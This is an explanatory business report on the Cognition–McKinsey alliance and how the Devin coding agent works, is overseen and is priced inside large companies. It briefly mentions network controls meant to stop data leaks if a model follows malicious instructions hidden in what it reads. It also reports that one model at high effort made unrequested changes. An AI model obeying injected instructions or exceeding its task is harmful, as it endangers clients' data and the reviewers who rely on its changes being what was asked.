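# The Cognition–McKinsey alliance to sell the Devin coding agent to large companies

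## What was announced, and who the two firms are

On Monday 16 November 2026, Cognition and the management consultancy McKinsey & Company announced an alliance to sell AI software engineering to large companies in the United States and Europe. Cognition is a San Francisco company that makes Devin, an AI software engineer. According to *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies* (Dina, 2026), McKinsey will help clients pick the engineering projects that matter most and redesign their teams and workflows around AI. It will also help them record the cost, speed and quality of their engineering work before the change, as a baseline for judging later results. Cognition will provide Devin, which does the engineering work and returns it for review.

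Russell Kaplan, Cognition's president, said the firms could help business leaders use the added engineering capacity and "connect it to measurable business outcomes and return on investment". Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner in McKinsey's technology, media and telecoms practice, explained the timing to Business Insider. He said many AI coding tools were useful only for narrow tasks until late 2025, but more capable models now handle longer and more autonomous work. He added that spreading such a tool through an organisation with 2,000 or even 20,000 developers is "a completely different thing".

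Hämäläinen's remark comes close to the commercial idea behind the alliance. One programmer can start using a coding tool in an afternoon, but a company with 20,000 programmers has to decide which systems the tool may reach, who checks its output, who pays for its use and what the staff will do with the time it frees. Managers make most of these decisions, and McKinsey sells help with them. In support, the firms cite a McKinsey survey of 334 product and engineering leaders, whose results ranged from doubled productivity to outright losses. Cognition also argues that Devin gives companies the performance of frontier models, the most capable AI models available, for 60% less, or "up to 60% less" in the wording of its *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer*.

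### Basic terms

A coding assistant suggests a few lines of code at a time to a programmer, who is still writing the program and accepts, edits or ignores each suggestion. A coding agent takes a description of a whole task, plans the steps, writes the code and tests it, and a person later reviews the finished work. Cognizant (2026), an IT services company that formed its own partnership with Cognition in January 2026, distinguishes Devin from coding assistants in this way.

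That finished work usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code, submitted for review. A reviewer may merge the change (accept it into the shared code), ask for corrections, or reject it. Cognition says that in a product it built with Amazon Web Services, Devin attaches test results and supporting evidence to each pull request, and the client's engineers decide when to merge the code and when to put it into use, according to the press release behind Business News This Week's *Cognition Launches Devin on AWS Transform*. The client therefore pays for Devin's work and for the hours its own engineers spend reviewing it.

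Legacy modernization means rewriting or moving old software that a business still depends on. Finding out what the old code does is often harder than writing the new code. A program may contain decades of business rules with incomplete documentation, and few of the people responsible for it may still be around to explain them. The same release cites a Forrester figure that 37% of enterprise decision-makers are pursuing plans to modernize core legacy systems, and an Amazon estimate that repetitive transformation work takes up 30% of organisations' software development resources. Amazon sells modernization services, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but the two figures explain why this work features so heavily in the sales pitch for coding agents.

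### Cognition

Observer dates the company's founding to 2023, whereas Cognition (2026) gives January 2024. Observer names the founders as Steven Hao, Walden Yang and Scott Wu, who is now the chief executive. The founding team included several medallists of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a global programming competition. In March 2024 the company unveiled Devin and called it the first AI software engineer. The launch video went viral, according to Shao's *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (2026). *Startup de IA que escreve código dobra receita em 4 meses* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business publication Exame, reports that Cognition also drew criticism for its early claims about Devin's performance.

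Cognition's annual recurring revenue, a measure of income from continuing contracts, grew from $1 million in September 2024 to $73 million by June 2025, according to Wu's figures in Observer. In July 2025 Cognition bought Windsurf, the maker of a code editor. OpenAI had tried and failed to buy Windsurf, and Google had then signed a multibillion-dollar licence for its technology and hired much of its leadership. Within days of the Google deal, Cognition acquired the remaining team, the intellectual property and the product. Recurring revenue more than doubled between that purchase and September 2025, when investors valued Cognition at $10.2 billion.

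For 2026, Cognition has published a different measure, its revenue run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. Companies usually multiply one month's sales by twelve, so a run rate of $1.4 billion would mean monthly sales of about $117 million. Cognition had not explained its own method by late September, according to Exame, which cited TechCrunch. Actual revenue for calendar year 2026 must be well below $1.4 billion, because the run rate was only about a third as high in May.

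The figures come from four posts Cognition published in 2026: *More Devins in More Places* in May, *Do it all with Devin* in early September, a note on the company's first billion later that month, and a funding announcement in December.

| Date in 2026 | Money raised | Valuation | Revenue run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May | over $1 billion | $26 billion | $492 million |
| 8 September | over $2 billion | $48 billion | almost $900 million |
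| 25 September | no new round | no new valuation | just past $1 billion |
| 3 December | over $3 billion | $78 billion | over $1.4 billion |

Press reports put Cognition's September run rate at either nearly $900 million or more than $1 billion. Both figures are right for their dates. The rate grew by a little under a fifth each month between late May and early September, and at that pace it would have risen from $900 million to roughly $990 million in seventeen days.

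Each of the year's three funding rounds valued Cognition at between 52 and 56 times its run rate at the time. Investors at that price are paying for years of further growth, and large companies with thousands of programmers are an obvious source of it. Bloomberg reports that the December valuation includes the new money, which puts Cognition's value before the round at about $75 billion.

Cognition rents a cluster of Nvidia servers for hundreds of millions of dollars a year and, despite its high run rate, may burn through as much as $800 million in cash in 2026, according to reporting by The Information that Exame cites. The three rounds raised more than $6 billion, so the company is in no immediate danger of running out of money.

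The December figure does not yet measure McKinsey's effect, because the alliance and the funding announcement were only seventeen days apart, while the rise from almost $900 million to over $1.4 billion covers nearly three months. Cognition was already selling to very large organisations on its own. Its December customer list includes Nvidia, GE Aerospace, Mercedes-Benz, NASA and the US Navy. It had also built up a sales presence in both of the alliance's markets. In the year to September 2026, it opened offices in London, Madrid and Washington, adding to its American hubs in San Francisco, New York and Austin.

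Cognition's position among AI companies is less secure than its valuation suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic supply it with models but also sell their own coding agents. Shao observes that their advances can therefore improve Devin while giving customers less reason to pay for it. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, another rival. SpaceX had also approached Cognition, according to Bloomberg. Cognition has stayed independent and uses this as a selling point, promising to combine models from several laboratories with its own instead of tying customers to one provider.

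### The bank and insurer counts

Alongside the announcement, Cognition said it works with six of the eight global systemically important banks and three of the six largest health insurers, Dina reports.

The bank count cannot be right as worded. Global systemically important banks are those whose failure could threaten the world's financial system, and the Financial Stability Board, the international body that publishes the official list, has for years named around thirty. Eight are American: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, BNY and State Street. The claim almost certainly refers to six of these eight. Cognition publicly names two of them, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, as customers. It also names Santander, a Spanish bank on the list, so its total across all countries is probably at least seven.

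The correction matters because the alliance will sell in Europe as well as America. Six out of eight banks suggests that Cognition has nearly won the market, whereas seven out of about thirty would be a good foothold, with most of the biggest banks in Europe and Asia still not known to be customers.

The insurer count is harder to verify because the claim includes neither a country nor a measure of size. Elevance Health, an American company, is the only health insurer on Cognition's published customer lists, so the ranking probably covers American insurers. In both claims, "works with" could mean anything from a trial by one department to a contract covering every engineer at the company.

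### McKinsey

Senior managers hire management consultants for weeks or months to study a problem, recommend a course of action and, often, help carry it out. James O. McKinsey founded McKinsey, one of the best-known consultancies, in Chicago in 1926. Its partners own it, and there is no share price or funding round from which an outsider could judge how much it stands to gain from AI work. Cognition's finances are much more visible than McKinsey's, at least in outline.

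McKinsey mainly contributes workflow redesign to the alliance, which means changing the steps, roles and approvals a company uses to make software rather than adding a tool to the existing steps. *Beyond the copilot* (Relyea, Lunawat and colleagues, 2026) set out the firm's reasoning three months before the announcement. It argues that only a few software teams are getting real results from AI, and that the key is to redesign the whole system of product development. The article is both research and a sales argument, since McKinsey published it and sells the redesign it recommends.

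McKinsey says it has helped more than 50 companies redesign their software development around AI. That is evidence of experience, which matters to a buyer choosing a consultant, but the count is McKinsey's own. "Helped redesign" could cover anything from a short diagnostic exercise to a year-long reorganisation, and the figure doesn't show how many of the companies ended up with cheaper, faster or better software. McKinsey gave the figure when the alliance was new, so it must largely reflect work done before the two firms began selling together.

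### The commercial terms

The firms' division of labour does not specify what a client pays or to whom. A consultancy normally charges for its people and a software company for use of its product, so the consulting fees would end when the consultants leave, while the charges for Devin would continue for as long as it is working. If McKinsey earned a share of what clients spend on Devin, it would have a financial reason to recommend projects that use a lot of it. It would not have that incentive if each firm kept its own fees.

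The alliance is probably not exclusive on either side. McKinsey's *Alliances and acquisitions* describes an "open ecosystem of alliances", and the firm has comparable arrangements with Cursor and OpenAI, both of which compete with Devin. Cognition also reaches clients through Cognizant and Infosys, two IT services companies that it says have built Devin into how they deliver projects. A company that hires McKinsey to choose its projects may therefore be offered other coding agents, and may be able to get Devin through another firm.

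Dina mentions Comarch, a European software company that is working with McKinsey and using Devin to rebuild an old product.

Kaplan did not attach a number to the phrase "measurable business outcomes." A client could make the phrase binding by writing a target into the contract, such as a percentage reduction in the cost of a given kind of change, measured against the baseline. McKinsey would then be helping both to choose the projects and to set that baseline. In June 2026 Cognition introduced a promise about results, which it calls an AI Productivity Guarantee. A company negotiating with the two firms would want to know whether that guarantee covers work that McKinsey selects, and which firm would pay if the gains fell short.

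## How Devin does a piece of work inside a company

How much a client saves with Devin depends largely on how often a person has to step in between the first request and the merged code. A made-up but ordinary project shows when that happens. An insurer wants to move an internal claims application from Java 8, a 2014 version of the programming language, to Java 25, released in 2025. Java's developers have since removed some features, including a built-in component for handling XML files, so a program that relied on it will fail until someone adds a replacement. Someone has to find and fix every such failure, then show that the application still pays the right claims.

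Before Devin's first request, an administrator connects it to the company's code host, often GitHub, and chooses the repositories it may use. A repository holds an application's code and the history of changes to it. The team also has to prepare an environment in which the application can run, with the right software, settings and passwords. In its notes on an interview with Cognition's chief product officer, the technology podcast Latent Space lists this setup among the hardest remaining problems. Old applications are likely to be the hardest to set up, since they may need a discontinued database or a connection that works only from inside the office network.

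### From the request to the merged code

An engineer at the insurer tags @Devin in the Slack thread where colleagues are discussing the upgrade, or assigns it a ticket in Jira, a task-tracking tool. This opens a session, one run of the agent on one task. According to Cognition's *Devin's Slack Etiquette*, Devin reads the full thread and recent messages in the channel for context, then posts its updates in the thread. For longer jobs, Cognition also offers a separate Slack channel for each session, with a live log of the agent's steps.

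Cognition's pages are inconsistent about how much of Slack Devin reads. According to its security documentation, Devin reads only the message that tags it and whatever people add to the thread, which would exclude recent messages in the channel. An insurer whose staff discuss customers' claims in Slack should get written confirmation from Cognition of what Devin reads before adding it to those channels.

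Cognition's *Your First Session* recommends starting in Ask mode unless the engineer already has a complete plan. In this mode, Devin searches the code and answers questions about it without changing anything. The engineer could ask which parts of the claims application depend on features that Java has dropped, which outside libraries need newer versions, and in what order to make the changes. Devin then drafts instructions for the next stage, which the engineer can correct. Misunderstandings are easiest to fix at this point because Devin hasn't written any code yet.

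The engineer then switches to Agent mode, in which Devin writes code, runs commands and browses the web. It works on a virtual machine, a software-simulated computer that usually runs in a data centre. Each session starts from a fresh copy of a prepared machine, so leftovers from a failed attempt do not carry over to the next. Devin makes its changes on a branch, a separate version of the code, so they do not affect the live application.

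Most of a Java upgrade consists of changing the version, trying to build the application, fixing the errors and repeating until the build succeeds. This suits an agent because each failed build produces an error message to work from, and the agent can tell when the step is finished without having to ask anyone.

Once the application builds and its existing tests pass, Devin opens a pull request. If the company has a template for the description, Devin uses it. Devin can split a large change into what Cognition calls stacked pull requests, which people review in a set order.

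Devin can also test the running application and record the screen. According to Cognition's *Testing and Recordings*, Devin offers the test after opening the pull request, and a person accepts with a click. Devin starts the application, logs in and reads the changes to choose the most important path through the program. For the insurer, that might mean entering a claim, approving it and checking the payment on the screen. Devin sends this plan to the engineer, who can correct it. Once the company's automated checks have passed and Devin has dealt with any review comments, it clicks through the path in a browser and sends back an annotated video.

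Cognition says it hopes the reviewer will watch the clip, decide the change works and merge it. That may be enough for a new button on a web page, but the worst errors in the claims application are probably in places that no screen displays, such as an overnight payment run or a rounding rule. Cognition recommends using a company's existing test suites for fuller coverage, but old applications often have few tests, which is one reason companies are afraid to change them. The insurer would be wise to have Devin write tests for the old version first and then run them on the new one.

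A human reviewer, ideally someone who knows the claims application, now reads the changes. A companion tool groups related changes and lists possible bugs. Cognition's *Devin Review* says to check each finding against the code. This is sensible because one company's software both wrote the code and searched it for faults, and it may go wrong in the same place both times.

If the reviewer comments that a date conversion is wrong, Devin pushes a correction to the same pull request, as long as nobody has archived the session. It also tries to fix failed automated checks and, if the client has switched on Auto-Fix, the bugs that the review tool finds. Cognition's *Closing the Agent Loop* promises "no human in the loop" for these mechanical repairs. Software may already have reviewed and corrected the pull request several times before a person opens it.

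Releasing the merged upgrade to the claims staff is usually a further step with an approval of its own.

### Splitting a large job among parallel agents

Suppose the insurer has forty applications on the old version of Java. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) introduced a way to handle jobs of this size, in which one session coordinates the work and assigns pieces of it to other sessions. Each of these has its own virtual machine, command line and browser, and checks its changes before reporting back.

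The coordinator writes the instructions for each session and can cap how much computing it uses. It gets a notice when a session finishes or needs input. It also sends clarifications, stops stuck sessions, resolves conflicts between different sessions' changes and compiles the results. In Cognition's example, the coordinator splits a fifty-file migration into independent packages and assigns each to its own session. If a job has fixed stages, a user can ask for the coordination to run as a script, which keeps a record and can resume where it stopped.

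How well this works depends on how independent the pieces are. If the forty applications share an in-house library, somebody has to upgrade that library first, or the forty sessions may each produce a different workaround. A careful team would upgrade one application, review it thoroughly and save the procedure as a skill, Cognition's term for a file of reusable instructions. The other thirty-nine sessions can then follow the skill, but they could also repeat any mistake in it, so the first review deserves far more of the team's time than later ones.

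Under this arrangement, the same few reviewers can also receive forty pull requests in one afternoon, which may make review the bottleneck.

### What Devin Bots add

An ordinary coordinator handles one job, while a Devin Bot keeps working toward an ongoing goal. Cognition launched Bots on 17 November 2026, the day after the McKinsey announcement. The insurer could tell a Bot to keep all the company's applications on a supported version of Java. As the launch note in Cognition's *Release Notes* describes the process, the Bot would break that goal into tasks, run Devin sessions in parallel and keep each session going until its pull request was ready to merge.

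Ordinary Devin sessions can already draw on saved notes about a user's preferences and past corrections. Cognition calls the daily process that tidies these notes "dreaming". A Bot has its own memory, which the software refines every night and is meant to hold context for weeks. If the claims team decides in the first week to leave a fragile reporting module alone until the end of the quarter, the Bot should still apply that decision in the fourth week. An outdated note would last just as long, so somebody at the client needs to read and correct the Bot's memory as they would other internal documentation.

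Shao reports that a Bot appears in Slack under its own name, takes instructions from several colleagues, and contacts people when it cannot continue or needs a decision. In the Java upgrade, it might need someone to decide whether to replace an abandoned library or pay another company to maintain it. Two colleagues may want different things from the same Bot, so the client has to decide whose instructions it should follow.

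Bots can also save automations, which are standing instructions to start work on a schedule or after an event such as a failed check. Administrators of large accounts can require a person's approval before a Bot saves one. This setting matters because a single approved automation may start hundreds of sessions that nobody individually requested.

Cognition told Shao that use of Bots grew tenfold in two weeks among dozens of early customers. New products can grow that fast from a tiny base, and growth in use does not measure how much of the work people kept. By early December the product had been public for less than three weeks, so outside the early trials there had hardly been time to test the promise of projects that run for weeks.

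### The AWS Transform integration

Cognition's integration with AWS Transform, released on 3 December 2026, shows in more detail how Devin works on legacy modernization. AWS Transform is an Amazon service that converts old code into a modern form. Devin takes over after the conversion. At that point the code is still far from usable, since it may not build, may have no tests, and needs servers and databases to run on.

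A program called an orchestrator connects AWS Transform and Devin. It runs in the customer's own AWS account, according to the announcement in Business News This Week. When an engineer assigns a task inside AWS Transform, the orchestrator connects the job to a Devin session and hands over the job's context and any available results of the conversion, such as the new code and reports on it. It then relays messages in both directions, so the engineer can talk to Devin without leaving AWS Transform.

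Devin can restructure the converted code and fix errors that stop it from building or running. It can write "infrastructure as code", the files AWS uses to create the servers, networks and databases the application needs. It can also set up monitoring and the automated pipeline that tests and releases each new version. It writes tests for single functions, for components working together and for the whole application. The resulting pull requests appear as review tasks in AWS Transform, where engineers approve them or ask for changes.

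The tests need sceptical review. If Devin derives them from the converted code, they can confirm only that the new program behaves as written, not that it matches the old one. Suppose the insurer's old system contained a special rule for policies sold before 1990 and the conversion dropped it. Tests based on the new code would still pass. It is safer to run the old and new programs on the same past claims, compare the payments, and have somebody from the claims department judge any differences.

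Engineers here also approve much more than application code. A mistake in an infrastructure file can expose a database to the internet. A change to the pipeline can weaken the checks that every later pull request must pass, including Devin's. A company can require a specialist to approve any change to these files, however small, and in a project like this it probably should.

### Access, passwords and approval

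When an administrator connects GitHub, Devin gets access either to all of a company's repositories or to a selected list. According to Cognition, Devin uses the permissions that the organisation has given it, not those of the employee who starts a session. A junior programmer who cannot open the payments repository in GitHub might therefore be able to reach it through Devin. Large clients can reduce this risk by dividing their repositories among separate Devin organisations. Cognition is also gradually introducing finer controls, including a report of every repository where access in Devin differs from access in GitHub, but these are off by default and clients have to request them.

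When administrators connect Devin to an outside service, such as a database or a monitoring system, they can set each of the service's tools to "allow", "needs approval" or "block". The possible tools vary widely, and one ready-made Bot orders food through DoorDash. Security profiles restrict which network addresses and services a session can reach. Wu, Cognition's chief executive, told Shao that the network controls should prevent unauthorised transfers of data even if a model follows malicious instructions hidden in something it reads. An agent that browses the web and reads other people's comments can encounter such instructions, and a short list of permitted addresses is a better defence than relying on the model's judgement.

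Passwords and keys belong in a store that Cognition calls Secrets. An administrator can save one for the whole organisation or for a single repository, and employees can keep personal ones. If Devin needs a login during a test, it asks for one and saves it there for future sessions. An engineer who enters a personal password may therefore give Devin access for much longer than intended. A test account with invented customers is safer. For several large cloud services, a company can avoid stored keys by giving Devin short-lived access that expires automatically. Devin runs on separate cloud computers, away from the passwords on engineers' laptops.

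The code normally goes to machines that Cognition runs. Cognition says clients with a dedicated or on-premises deployment keep all their data within their own systems. A bank that wants this arrangement should settle it before the first project, because it affects how everything else is set up.

Several of the settings that decide how often Devin waits for a person have defaults that a buyer may not expect.

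| Step | Default | What the client can change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parallel sessions | Devin starts them without asking | A user can choose to approve each batch |
| Repairing failed automated checks | Devin does this by itself | Administrators can turn it off |
| Testing the running application | Devin offers and waits for a click | A user can approve tests in advance |
| Training models on an enterprise client's data | Cognition does not do this | The client can give written consent |

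The most important choice is which changes a person must approve. Teams that use Devin Bots can specify which changes need human review and which low-risk edits the system may approve and merge automatically, according to UA.News' *Cognition unveils Devin Bots for managing AI agents*. In the McKinsey alliance, Devin returns its work for review. A client can review every change or relax that requirement, and the cost of review will push clients to relax it as the number of changes grows.

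It is hard to define "low-risk" changes by size, because one altered digit in a configuration file can stop payments, while a thousand spelling corrections in a manual can do little harm. A list of files and systems where changes always need a person's approval is easier to enforce. Cognition recommends branch protection, a GitHub feature that blocks a merge until the required checks have passed. An administrator who also wants to require human approval has to turn that on separately.

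### Who answers for a faulty change

Cognition says in its documentation that Devin's output is the customer's intellectual property. It also warns that Devin can hallucinate (produce plausible falsehoods), introduce bugs or suggest insecure code, and recommends that people review the work. A client that merges a faulty change would therefore normally bear the consequences, unless its contract gives it a claim against Cognition or McKinsey.

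A setting partly determines who is recorded as responsible for Devin's work at a client company. Devin can open a pull request under its own name or under the name of the employee who asked for the work. GitHub does not let the author of a pull request approve it. If Devin is listed as the author, the employee who asked for the work may be able to approve it, and the company loses its usual second reviewer without anyone having decided to remove that check. If the employee is listed as the author, a colleague has to approve the pull request, but the history credits the employee with code they may never have read. In either case, the company can keep the second reviewer by requiring approval from someone other than the employee who asked for the work.

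Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have less freedom here because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to them since January 2025. Under DORA, a firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for its own legal obligations. It must assess a supplier before signing, keep a register of its technology contracts and include certain terms in them, such as where the supplier will process data and how the client can end the agreement. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs the right to inspect and audit the supplier and a realistic plan for leaving it.

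Devin very likely supports a critical function if it rewrites the bank's payments system, but probably doesn't if it only updates the staff canteen's website. The bank would also have to consider the companies that supply Cognition's models and cloud machines, because a failure at any of them could stop the work. Leaving Cognition may be easier than leaving many other suppliers, because the finished code is in the bank's own repositories, where another agent or a human team can continue. A Bot's memory and automations would be harder to move.

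DORA also requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems in a controlled way. Its detailed rules require those who approve a change to be independent of those who request or carry it out. The rules do not mention coding agents. A bank that let Devin merge low-risk edits automatically would have to persuade its supervisor that a rule written in advance amounts to approval, and that the people who wrote the rule were independent enough of those who benefit from it. A named human approver is much easier to defend for changes close to payments or customer accounts.

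### Which tasks suit Devin, and where it fails

As a rule of thumb, Cognition says Devin can most likely do a task that would take a person three hours or less, and it advises users to break longer jobs into smaller sessions. Its guide *When to Use Devin* stresses above all that software should be able to check whether the task succeeded, for example by compiling the program or running a set of tests. For large companies, *Best Practices* describes the ideal project as a valuable one that divides into isolated, repetitive subtasks. Moving hundreds of similar programs from one language or database to another fits that description.

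The three-hour limit is probably too cautious for such work. Cognition's *Devin Annual Performance Review 2025* (2025) describes a large bank that was migrating hundreds of thousands of files, each of which took engineers 30 to 40 hours and Devin three or four. Repetition may explain how Devin could manage tasks ten times longer than the limit. A team can refine its instructions on the first few files and reuse them on the rest, which it can't do with a one-off task.

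Devin does worse when nobody can say what a correct result looks like, which is common in legacy modernization. A Java upgrade has a clear test, because the application should behave exactly as before. But replacing a forty-year-old claims system raises questions that people can't answer from the code alone. An odd rule in the old system may be a legal requirement, a favour to a former customer or a bug. Devin can find and describe the rule, but someone at the insurer has to decide whether to keep it.

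Other failures are more ordinary. Devin may be unable to reach an application behind a login page or on a private network, and then has to ask for help. The application may crash during a test. If the environment is incomplete, Devin can use up a session before the real work begins. When Devin repeatedly hits a session's usage limit, Cognition says the task may be too complex and suggests providing more context or splitting the task into smaller pieces for the next attempt, though the client still pays for the failed one.

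A pull request that looks right but has a subtle fault is a worse failure than a session that stops with an error. The error wastes some computing and a few minutes of attention. The faulty pull request passes the checks, takes up a reviewer's time and may cause damage months later, when nobody connects the damage with the upgrade.

### How often people merge Devin's work

The merge rate, the share of an agent's pull requests that people merge, is the most common rough measure of whether the work is usable. In its 2025 review, Cognition put Devin's rate at 67%, up from 34% a year earlier. At that rate, reviewers look at about one and a half pull requests for every one they merge, down from about three.

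Cognition produced both figures. Devin improved, but customers also learned which tasks to give it, which could have affected the rate too. A shift toward simple migrations would raise the rate even if Devin stayed the same. The 67% figure is a year old and predates several generations of the models Devin uses, so today's rate could well be higher.

Cognition's more recent numbers measure its own use of Devin instead. It merged 659 of Devin's pull requests into its own code in one week in February 2026, and Latent Space reports that Devin's share of commits (saved sets of changes) in the company's repositories rose from 16% to 80%. Cognition evidently relies on Devin, but neither number includes the pull requests that its engineers rejected, and few customers will have staff who know Devin as well as the people who build it.

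Independent evidence comes mainly from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, presented AIDev, a dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents, including Devin. The agents often worked faster than people, but their changes tended to be structurally simpler, and maintainers accepted their pull requests less often. Those agents are now well out of date, so the comparison with people is mainly of historical interest.

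*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the five agents using 7,156 pull requests from the same dataset. Devin was the only one whose acceptance rate rose consistently over time, which supports the direction of Cognition's own figures, if not their exact size. People accepted about 82% of the agents' changes to documentation and 66% of their new features, a gap wider than the usual difference between agents. A company that compares merge rates without accounting for the type of task may therefore reward the agent with the easiest work.

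The acceptance rate for changes in open-source projects could be lower or higher than the rate at a bank. Open-source maintainers may turn down a competent change because they never wanted it, whereas a bank's engineers have usually asked for Devin's work. On the other hand, many public repositories belong to one person, who can merge a change after a quick look, while a bank's change may need approval from a security team and the owners of every system it touches. A bank's code is also private, so the models probably weren't trained on anything quite like it, and much of the information a programmer needs may be known only to long-serving staff.

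Mistakes can also have more serious consequences inside a company. A hobbyist can merge a doubtful change and fix it next week, but a bank that does the same with its payments system may have to report an incident to its regulator. The bank's reviewers may therefore reject work that an open-source maintainer would accept, or spend hours correcting it before they merge it. A pull request corrected this way still counts as a success, although a person did much of the work.

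Automatic merging makes the merge rate even harder to interpret. Once a client allows low-risk edits through without review, the rate will rise because no reviewer can reject those pull requests. A bank that tries Devin should count automatic merges separately. For the other pull requests, it should record how long people spent on each one and how many they later had to undo.

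## Which AI models do the work, and what it costs

Devin runs on AI models from several companies, including Cognition itself. Each time Devin reads a file, plans a change or answers a reviewer, it uses one of these models, which costs money. Prices vary greatly, so Cognition tries to lower the bill by giving each task to the cheapest model that can do it well. Art Levy, its vice president of global partnerships, said in an interview quoted by Dina that simple tasks don't need the most expensive models. Cognition says it tests models on more than 100 categories of software task to decide which to use.

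### Outside models and Cognition's own

The outside models come mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In autumn 2026, Devin's users could choose large models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 or much cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5.

Cognition trains its own models, whose names begin with SWE for software engineering, from existing models. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition trained the July model of that name from Kimi K2.7, a model by the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. SWE-2 followed in September and SWE-2.1 in late November, both trained from the larger Kimi K3.

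Cognition adds reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts many tasks and gets a reward for good results. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the reward for each attempt as:

R = S − λC

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the attempt's cost, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. If λ were 0.1 per dollar, a success that cost $1 would score 0.9 and one that cost $3 would score 0.7, so the model learns to avoid wasted steps. Users can choose how much effort SWE-2 puts into a task, and each effort level has its own λ.

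At medium effort, SWE-2 scored higher than the previous model, SWE-1.7, on Cognition's main coding test and cost 81% less. It typically began changing code after 18 steps, compared with 48 for SWE-1.7, which users had criticised for exploring too much on simple tasks.

Some clients will object to the models' Chinese origin. When it launched SWE-1.7, Cognition called such concerns "real" and reported that Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns. It said it had trained SWE-1.7 specifically on trustworthiness. Cognition can run its own version of Moonshot's model elsewhere, so a client's code need not go to Moonshot. But a bank that forbids models of Chinese origin would lose some of Devin's cheapest options, and should ask how to exclude those models before it relies on any promised saving.

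### How Fusion divides a task

Fusion is a mode in which Devin uses an expensive frontier model and a cheaper model, which Cognition calls the sidekick, on the same task. The frontier model plans and reviews the work, and the sidekick carries out most of it. In the insurer's Java upgrade, the sidekick might search the claims application for every use of the missing XML component. The frontier model would then decide how to replace it and give the sidekick small, well-defined edits to make.

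Fusion has to divide the work carefully because of how model companies price their models. They charge per token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of one. An agent takes many steps, and at each one the model has to process the code, the instructions and its own previous work again. Model companies cache this text and charge much less for rereading it.

According to Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026), Fable 5.1 reads about 3 million tokens from the cache on a typical test task, takes in 70,000 new ones and writes 21,000. The cached tokens cost 25 cents per million. The new ones work out at about $12 per million, nearly fifty times as much. If Devin switched models halfway through, the second model would have to read the whole conversation at the higher price. Cognition therefore gives the sidekick its own cached context and sends it only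 limited subtasks.

Caching also makes list prices a poor guide to actual costs. Fable 5.1's output costs $50 per million tokens, twice as much as that of Anthropic's Opus 5. But in Cognition's test Fable 5.1 cost 24% less per task, at $2.68 against $3.51, because it used fewer tokens and had cheaper cache reads. At higher effort, which costs more, Fable 5.1 solved more tasks but also made more unrequested changes, and its overall score fell.

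### The claim of frontier performance for 60% less

Cognition does not name a test or a comparison model for the 60% claim on Devin's home page. Its June 2026 Fusion announcement, *Frontier Performance at 60% Lower Cost*, uses the same percentage in its title. But *Devin Fusion*, an analysis of the launch results by the software vendor eesel AI, gives Cognition's figure as 35%.

Most of Cognition's cost comparisons use FrontierCode, its own benchmark of whether a code change is good enough to merge. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, along with detailed grading criteria. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, however good the rest is.

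The saving depends on which models are compared. The first three rows below use the launch results, with percentages calculated from the costs. The last two use Cognition's posts from August and September.

| Cheaper option | Compared with | Scores | Model cost per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion at launch | Opus 4.8 | 47.9 and 48.8 | $2.38 and $3.24 | 27% |
| Fusion at launch | GPT-5.5 | 47.9 and 44.8 | $2.38 and $3.64 | 35% |
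| Fusion with Fable 5 | Fable 5 alone | 57.6 and 57.0 | $3.00 and $5.12 | 41% |
| Fusion in August | Fable 5.1 alone | 63.2 and 63.6 | $1.43 and $2.68 | 47% |
| SWE-2 alone | Fable 5.1 | 50.0 and 50.9 | not stated | 64% |

eesel AI describes the 35% as a saving over Opus 4.8, but the costs show that it fits GPT-5.5. The last row uses a different and evidently harder set of tasks, so its scores are not comparable with those above it.

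Fusion saves less than 50% in these comparisons, and only SWE-2 on its own saves more than 60%. SWE-2 also scored higher than Fable 5.1 on two other coding tests but fell far behind on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work, with 27.3% against 55.8%.

Cognition's SWE-2 also struggled on a harder version of the company's own benchmark. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solutions in the new version change 67% more files on average. SWE-2's score fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, while the score of Anthropic's newer model, Opus 5.5, fell only from 54.6% to 45.5%. This suggests that cheap models fall further behind as jobs get larger, and McKinsey's clients are likely to want large jobs done.

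SWE-2.1 has since closed much of the gap. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), it scores 41.3 on FrontierCode 2.0, six points behind Opus 5.5. It is still 16 points behind on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 18 points behind on SWE Marathon. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 also beats it on Terminal-Bench but scores less than half as high on FrontierCode. Cognition's training may therefore have helped most with the kind of work Cognition itself measures.

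All these savings are in model spending alone, which FrontierCode 2.0 measures as an average per attempt at the model companies' public prices. That figure leaves out the client's reviewers, the work of preparing an environment and McKinsey's fees. It also differs from what a client pays Cognition, which sets its own prices and could keep part of the saving.

A rival product with a similar name provides independent support for mixing models. *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured GitHub's system at $5.59 per task. Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 5.5 at its highest setting, cost $11.42 and scored two points higher. It therefore seems reasonable to hope that mixing models can cut model costs by up to about half with little loss of quality. A client should treat a 60% saving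 as a best case until its own projects show otherwise.

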